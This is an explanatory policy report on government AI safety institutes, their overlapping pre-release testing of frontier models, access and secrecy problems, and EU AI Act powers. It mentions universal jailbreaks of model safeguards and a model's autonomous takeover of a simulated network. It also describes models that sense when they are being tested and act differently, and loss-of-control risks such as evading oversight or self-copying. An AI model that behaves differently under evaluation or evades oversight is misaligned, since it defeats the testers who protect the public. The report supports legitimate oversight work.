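# National AI safety institutes and the burden of overlapping audits on AI developers

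## Why governments test advanced AI and which bodies do it

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. More than ten governments now have one or have promised one, under various names. Nearly all of these bodies rely on a company's consent to test its models.

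National AI safety institutes are no longer the only bodies asking to test advanced AI models. The European Union now requires evaluations by law, and several developers (the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) have pledged to have outsiders check their models. Developers complain that a single model can now attract several requests for access, documents and testing, and that the requests sometimes conflict. The size of the burden depends partly on how many bodies exist and which of them make requests of developers. It also depends on why governments wanted their own testers, because some of their reasons call for many testers and others for only one.

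### Models, evaluations and audits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first international AI Safety Summit used a similar definition. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that they meant models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary model now, so a body that tests frontier models has to start again with every major release, and so does the developer who answers its requests.

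An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that runs the British institute, set out four groups of things to test in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

- capabilities that would help someone misuse the model, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a weapon
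- capabilities that could worsen social harms, such as manipulation or discrimination
- the safety and security of the system itself
- abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. One way to evaluate them is to time how long a skilled attacker takes to get past them. In December 2025, DSIT reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

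An audit is an independent check of whether a developer meets stated rules or its own commitments. An auditor may draw on evaluations but examines the company's conduct. For example, Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them in time. Finding the vulnerabilities was an evaluation. If OpenAI had promised in writing to fix every such vulnerability before release, an auditor would read the promise, ask for the list of findings, check the date of each fix against the release date and see who signed off, perhaps without testing the model. The results of an audit and an evaluation can differ, since a developer may keep every promise and still have a model with alarming abilities, or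 skip the tests on a fairly harmless one.

AI evaluations also produce findings rather than a certificate. DSIT wrote at the start that its institute would not declare any system safe, would take no responsibility for release decisions, and might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. Another government then has to decide what an evaluation's findings mean, whereas it can choose to honour a car's crash-test certificate.

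### The reasons governments gave

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that governments should not rely on AI developers "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023). He said the developers were the only people testing the safety of AI, and that they had an incentive to build the best models quickest. DSIT added that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work took place inside the large companies, that there was no common standard of quality, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

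At least some of the companies that now face many requests publicly welcomed government testing at the time. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a press release from the summit, includes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called government capacity to measure and monitor models critical to managing the risks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also welcomed the new institute. Companies are unlikely to criticize their host in a government press release, but their statements are still relevant to the later dispute over burdens.

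Another argument for government testing is access to secret information. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone trying to build a chemical weapon, a tester must know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. Sunak said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Microsoft made the same point in May 2026, when it agreed to tests by the American and British institutes. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that such testing depends on expertise "uniquely held" by those institutes and the agencies they work with, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

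Ministries also had little AI expertise of their own. When the UK set up a small AI taskforce in 2023, its chair, Ian Hogarth, found that DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his degree. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) centred its first progress report on this shortage and claimed to have gathered researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience within 11 weeks. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that Oliver Ilott, who directed the institute that followed, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that the core problem for governments was "one of ignorance". He warned that policymakers would keep being surprised unless this changed.

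Sunak gave this ignorance as a reason to prefer testing to legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Critics see this as an excuse. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, records the worry that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter rules, and the reply that good rules need the technical knowledge institutes build up. The UK has a large institute and still no law on frontier AI, which is consistent with the critics' suspicion but also with a government that simply prefers voluntary arrangements.

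Some of these reasons call for more testers than others. If the concern is that companies are grading their own work, one competent, independent body that everyone trusted would be enough, wherever it was based. Classified knowledge is a reason for several governments to test. A government that will not tell an ally what it knows about nerve agents cannot share its test either, and an ally that sees only the result has to take it on trust. The shortage of expertise gives every government some reason to run its own tests, since officials learn by doing, but much of that learning could happen on models already on sale, with little burden on the developer. Much of the dispute over duplication is about which of these purposes a given test serves.

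### Diplomatic and industrial motives

Governments also openly hoped to benefit from this work. Sunak told his audience that making the UK a leader in safe AI would attract more of the jobs and investment that the technology would bring. DSIT wanted a "global hub" for safety research. Britain seeks a leading part in managing AI's risks although, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, it is not home to any of the major AI developers. An institute that companies trust gives such a country influence that its own industry could not provide.

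In the United States, the argument for testing is commercial. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) argues that the US institute supports the country's lead in AI, because businesses avoid buying models they can't trust. The precedent is facial recognition testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses the institute. Since 2017 NIST has tested software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by how accurately it judges whether two photographs show the same person, so that buyers can compare products. The analogy is reasonable, though testers have no similarly clear right answer against which to judge a model's usefulness to a bioweapons programme.

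Researchers who study the institutes also point to diplomacy. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) does not try to explain why the institutes arose, but it lists cooperation as a core function alongside research and standards. It describes institutes using their technical focus and government backing to bring countries together and build scientific consensus. It also notes that some bodies count as safety institutes partly because they play this role abroad. Araujo, Fort and Guest expected Singapore's research centre and the EU AI Office to represent their jurisdictions when the institutes first met. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Digital Watch interprets Japan's emphasis on shared standards as a strategic choice to place itself near the centre of international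 rule-making. An institute founded mainly to give a country a seat in such meetings may never ask a developer for anything, which is one reason to treat counts of institutes with caution.

### The Bletchley agreement and the spread of institutes

The British institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. By then, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it access.

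On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies reached an agreement on testing AI models. The government participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join this agreement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a landmark agreement under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

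The text is much softer than the speech. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement recording the agreement, participants "acknowledged" that someone must assess risks before and after deployment. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing. They also "plan to" share results with other countries where a developer releases the model, if they can do so safely and appropriately. The agreement does not oblige companies to submit models or governments to accept each other's findings.

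The statement also helps explain why testing later overlapped. It gives governments a role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", which suggests that each country would test its own models. But it also preserves every government's responsibility to protect its own citizens where companies deploy the models. The US can therefore claim a role in testing an American model because it was built there, while Britain, Japan or France can claim one because their citizens use it. The participants promised to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards, but didn't say what should happen in the meantime.

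The US Department of Commerce had announced its own institute, inside NIST, on 1 November. According to Brookings, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year it had published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute was small, with about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding by Araujo and colleagues' count.

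Japan founded its institute in February 2024, after leading the G7's work on AI in 2023. Many of its members, including some leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry, which keeps their expertise current but probably makes independence harder to demonstrate. Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes together as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office was set up around the same time, but it is a regulator that contains a safety unit.

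The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, brought South Korea and Singapore into the group and launched an international network of institutes. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. South Korea and Canada both launched institutes in November 2024. Canada's works directly for the government and also funds research through the national research council and an academic institute. France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025, and India announced an institute the same month. Australia and Kenya had signalled plans for institutes by the end of 2024, and Australia confirmed its institute in November 2025.

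The institutes founded later differ from the British one. Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that France, which gave innovation high priority, might start a second wave of institutes that promote AI's benefits as well as its safety, and that this approach would appeal more to developing countries. They thought there was too little evidence to say more. If they are right, the number of institutes could grow without an equal increase in requests to developers, because a body that studies AI in farming or health has little need for an unreleased frontier model.

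### The new names of 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI from here on). The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that it gained a team on criminal misuse and would partner with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

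Kore and Dhawan treat this as a fundamental change of direction. They note that the institute's public materials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes, and they quote Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. The critics are right about bias, as the government itself confirmed. The rest of the work appears to have changed less than the new name suggests. The AI Security Institute still lists among its subjects the loss-of-control questions of 2023: how reliably systems behave as intended, whether people can control systems that don't, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. A developer who hands over a model probably faces much the same tests as before, except those on discrimination.

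In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and ordered a review of everything done under it. This left the future of the American AI safety institute uncertain, as it had no permanent basis in statute. That March, Brookings urged Congress to make the institute permanent, but conceded that "safety" was a poor label because it evoked science-fiction fears and covered only one part of what makes a system trustworthy. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and asked it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

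Testing continued under the new name and expanded. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI had all agreed to give models to both CAISI and UK AISI before release. But CAISI's position in the argument over overlapping audits had changed, because CAISI, one of the world's two most experienced public testers, now also had the job of defending American companies against other governments' demands.

### How many bodies, and how many ask for early access

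The table compares the main bodies. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute and from the 2025/2026 annual report and research budget of its parent ministry, DSIT. Most of the other budgets come from Araujo and colleagues and date from 2024, so they allow only a rough comparison. A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Body | Founded | Parent ministry or agency | Budget or staff | Legal powers | Known to have tested an unreleased frontier model |
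|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year, over 100 technical staff (2025/26) | None | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| CAISI (US) | 2023 | Department of Commerce, within NIST | $10m, about a dozen staff (2024) | None | Yes, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m for set-up (2024) | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose sanctions | Not known |
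| Japan's institute | 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | – | None | Not known |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022, institute since 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | About US$37m for set-up (2022) | None | Not known |
| Canada's institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m (2024) | None | Not known |
| South Korea's institute | 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | – | None known | Not known |
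| France's institute | 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | – | None known | Not known |
| India's institute | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | – | None known | Not known |
| Australia's institute | Announced 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | None known | Not known |

Britain has a large lead in money and people. In February 2024 its institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). It now has more than 100, and spends about two thirds as much each year as it was originally given to last until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, though The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give the period it covers. The same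 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It is unclear whether that unit will make its own requests to developers, but overlap can also arise within one country.

Several reports would make the list longer. CEPA stated in 2026 that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had established institutes of their own. The article names no founding document, ministry or budget for any of the four, and other accounts support a weaker claim:

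- **Germany and Israel** appear in Kore and Dhawan as part of an emerging second wave, without details. In 2024 *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, had still counted Germany among the countries yet to announce a body.
- **Brazil** announced an institute at the Paris summit of February 2025, but with a focus on environmental applications.
- **China** had an "AI Safety Network" by 2024, in which Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and no Chinese-language website. In February 2025 Chinese research organisations launched a further association and presented it as the country's counterpart to the institutes. It links existing organisations, and does not look like a government agency with a testing programme.

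On present evidence, Brazil has announced an institute, China has associations rather than a proper institute, and the German and Israeli cases remain unconfirmed. One of the four may have founded a proper institute since. There are no reports of any of them testing an unreleased frontier model from a leading developer.

The table therefore lists ten bodies, two of which have a confirmed record of testing models before release. Only the EU AI Office can require developers to cooperate; the others must ask. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release, UK AISI was the only body outside the US given access to assess it, according to CEPA. But UK AISI is not guaranteed access to new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

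The two confirmed testers are a minimum, because access agreements are often confidential and other bodies may be testing models without public confirmation. When the British AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The true number is probably still small, because evaluating a frontier model takes scarce specialists whom the companies pay far more than governments do. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that many countries lack the money and expertise to do it well.

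Developers do not currently face a dozen governments all demanding early access. CEPA warns only that companies could end up with a patchwork of overlapping regimes if every government develops competing standards. That could happen if institutes that now study released models start seeking early access, or if developers invite them in. ITPro reports that Microsoft already plans to work with more institutes around the world, but through shared priorities and methods, which might reduce repeated testing just as easily as add to it.

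### Do institutes duplicate the standards bodies?

Some critics say the institutes also duplicate the work of technical standards organisations, which existed long before them. The best known of these is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. When an institute publishes its own guidance on how to test a model or manage a risk, a developer may end up reading two documents on the same subject. Digital Watch reports the criticism that these overlapping mandates create inefficiency, and Araujo and colleagues list redundancy among the main criticisms of the first wave of institutes.

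Defenders reply that the work of setting standards can be divided. Kristina Fort, who co-wrote the first-wave study, argued in separate work that the institutes are well placed to contribute to standards because they have their own technical staff, a mandate to work internationally and the power to bring governments and companies together. As Kore and Dhawan summarise her proposal, like-minded countries could develop standards for processes and management through the network of institutes, while the ISO committee, with its wider membership, would keep standards for interfaces and networking, which work only if nearly everyone adopts them.

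The reply is strong on testing. ISO does not run experiments on unreleased models and has no classified knowledge about weapons. A standard for measuring whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory also has to come from people who have tried to measure it, and in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies had. The objection is much weaker in the US anyway, because CAISI is part of NIST, which has set measurement standards for generations.

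The critics have a better case when institutes write guidance on risk management, which is ordinary work for a standards committee. DSIT promised in 2023 to collaborate with existing organisations "to avoid duplication", but set out no procedure for deciding which body should defer. Compatible guidance gives developers some extra reading, but they may have to run the same test twice if two documents define it differently.

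## How a government tests a model before release

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its developer releases it. Government tests usually go through the same stages. The government and the developer sign an agreement, choose which risks to test and arrange access to the model. The testers run their experiments and report to the developer, who may fix the problems and submit the model for a retest. Either side may then publish some of the results. The developer has to supply something at nearly every stage, so a test takes up its time beyond the days when the testers are using the model.

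### The agreement

Because the institutes depend on the developer's consent, the developer's first contribution is legal work. The two sides must agree on who may see the model and how they may use what they learn. For example, a US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to offer developers protection for confidential information and intellectual property, along with rules on cybersecurity and the risk from disloyal insiders.

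CAISI has agreements with five developers. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports, but CAISI did not explain in the announcement which terms had changed. Meta, which also trains large models, is not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part.

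NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives two aims beyond testing and joint research, which are voluntary product improvements and a clearer understanding within government of the international competition in AI. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down the total by developer or by whether the tests took place before or after release, so it gives little indication of how often any one company has to take part.

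UK AISI's agreements serve much the same purpose. Under its agreement with Microsoft, the two will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, ITPro reports. Microsoft's American agreement focuses more on building shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The British and American institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), but Microsoft still had to make an agreement with each. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI's access to new models stopped for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold them back.

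### Choosing the risks

The testers then decide what to look for. CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the government had given CAISI by November 2026. UK AISI tests for these risks and for loss of control. At this stage the developer mainly supplies background information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that even basic facts help evaluators interpret what they see, such as whether the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests or whether the model reasons out of sight before it answers.

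Experts from other US agencies may join CAISI's evaluations. Many belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government. CAISI convenes the taskforce, which regularly gives feedback on the tests. CAISI also works with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and with the intelligence agencies. This gives a small office access to classified knowledge about weapons without each agency making a separate request to the developer.

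Since June 2026, however, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, has also had a testing role. The executive order told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking abilities, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

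The White House finalised the scheme in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the text on 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The federation wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to assess the models, though it accepts that this would take extra time.

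Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare, since they cannot see the threshold. Because CAISI leads the unclassified tests, two bodies within the US government alone may now test a model's hacking ability.

### What the developer hands over

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, and the kind of access limits what they can conclude. The simplest kind is the interface that customers use. Outside evaluators mostly connect through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that some evaluators get subsidised use or higher limits on how much they can send. This access is enough to study what the public will be able to do with the model and how well its safeguards hold. It adds little security risk if the developer is about to give customers the same access.

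Testers learn little about a model's ability from a refusal, because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not be able to do so. They therefore ask for a version with reduced safeguards, which NIST says developers frequently give to CAISI. Testing this version gets them closer to the upper limit of what the model can do, and comparing it with the ordinary version lets them measure how much the safeguards achieve. But anyone who stole a tester's login could also use this version, which refuses very little.

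Reasoning traces are the notes that many models write while working towards an answer. They can help testers see whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or took one wrong turn early on. They may also contain signs that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports a warning from Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Traces are imperfect evidence because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. Developers worry that rivals could use traces to learn how a model gets better results by doing more work on each question, a method that OpenAI guarded closely when it released o1.

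Internal documents describe the training data, training methods and safeguards, which helps testers explain a model's results. For example, when GPT-4 drew a unicorn by writing graphics code, it looked like general reasoning, but this was less impressive to anyone who knew that the training data might contain many animal drawings in the same code. Sharing these documents carries mostly commercial and legal risks, because they may contain trade secrets or reveal the use of personal or copyrighted data. A detailed description of the safeguards would also help someone who wanted to break them.

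Testers can study a model most deeply when they have access to its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. They can examine what happens inside the model as it answers and automate the search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. This access also carries the greatest risk, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and the developer cannot switch it off. One intermediate option is for the developer to share the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which lets testers reach a reliable average with fewer repeated runs. However, an attacker can use those probabilities to work out part of the model's design.

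### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also want to keep some information private, especially their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Evaluators want to know how the developer built the model, while developers want to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and keeping the model secure. The obvious way for developers to check is to watch the evaluators work, but this may reveal the test questions.

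If test questions end up in the next model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous or classified. A developer who knows the method could improve the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

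When testers use a developer's API, the developer can record everything they send. Some developers offer not to keep these records, but it is unclear whether testers get this option or could verify that the developer kept its word. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private questions off OpenAI's servers.

Testing in a classified environment, which CAISI's agreements allow, may protect the test questions better. But testers on a government network that is cut off from the internet cannot reach a model on the developer's servers. The developer would probably have to install a copy on that network, which would leave its own secrets more exposed.

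Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways to keep both the model and the test questions confidential. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, if both sides could agree on one. Cryptography might one day prove that a developer had kept no record of a test, though they knew of no work on this. The third option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip where the model could answer the questions without either side seeing the other's secrets. An early demonstration worked only for simple benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the tester.

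Some people at AI companies think evaluators should be less secretive about their methods. After the non-profit evaluator now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that giving testers greater access to the model would bring many of the same benefits and keep them independent, even if they had to rediscover things the developer already knew. This is reasonable if testers have months, but they may prefer the developer's help if they have only two weeks.

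### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but kept from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

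These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. UK AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. Going from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. It could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Ten attempts can use a billion tokens, so computing power is part of the cost of supplying access.

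In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

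A single completion is enough to show that a model can carry out such an attack under the conditions of the test. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. The model's failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. In April it got stuck in the ordinary office systems of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment, and the newer version completed the range a month later. On The Last Ones it was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and an attacker with more money could have let it continue.

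Chance can also have a large effect on the result when there are only ten attempts. For three completions out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the rise from three to six completions is weak evidence on its own.

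The biggest limitation is that the range had no security staff and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. It plans to build ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks, partly because undefended ones will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models.

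Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes another objection from sceptics. GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the more alarming predictions. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that block dangerous requests from ordinary users, so the lack of a catastrophe may be due more to the safeguards than to limits in the model's abilities.

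### Findings, fixes and publication

Testers report their findings to the developer, which must then assign staff to reproduce and fix each problem. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, and that outside testers it had brought in had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI was unable to run the tests needed to check this.

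A proper retest requires the developer to supply the repaired version and give testers enough time to attack it, just when the developer most wants to launch. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, although it accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans some of them. That is a fair criticism of how the final version was checked, but the first test was still useful because OpenAI might otherwise have released the model with the flaw.

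How much the public learns varies from test to test. UK AISI described its Mythos Preview runs in some detail. Developers usually publish a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that it may include little about how outside testers reached their results. In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban was either partial or temporary, since NIST later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

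Transformer also noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It took this as a sign that UK AISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, is better at the work. That may be right, but system cards are a poor measure of CAISI's work because CAISI can test in classified settings and may not be free to share what it finds.

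Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether politics has influenced a test. In November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the renamed American centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### Short deadlines, late changes and no veto

The clearest figures on deadlines come from private evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Governments may get more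 time. The American scheme allows up to 30 days, but developers can offer less, and a tester that insists on more risks getting no access.

A developer may also change the model after the test, so the results no longer describe the product on sale. There may be good reasons for the change, as when OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5, but a dishonest developer could submit a cautious version and release a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version a unique identifier, which need not reveal anything about how the model works, and suggest that cryptography might later prove that the tested and released versions match. This would show whether the model had changed, but someone would have to test it again to find out whether the change mattered.

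Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the power to block a release, even if a thorough test produces alarming results. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, as Transformer points out. When the Trump administration did restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, with little effect on the decision.

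Developers can currently launch a model on schedule even if it receives a bad report from testers. Transformer argues that developers should no longer decide for themselves what is safe to release. A legal duty to submit models for testing would give testers more leverage over deadlines and access, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted law could force developers to expose their models to theft.

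## Audits and evaluations required by law or pledged by developers

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer submit a model or postpone a launch. The European Union and three American states have imposed legal duties on developers, but few of these involve outside testing. Mostly, developers must document how they manage risk, publish a version of that document and report serious incidents. Only the EU can demand access to a model to test it, and only Illinois requires a yearly audit. In 2026 developers and the White House also made promises about outside auditors and evaluators, but there are no penalties for breaking them.

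### The European Union's power to demand a model

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

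Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They may do all the testing themselves.

The AI Office can check this work in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for documents and information, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. If that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. It may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, and it can demand access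 to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

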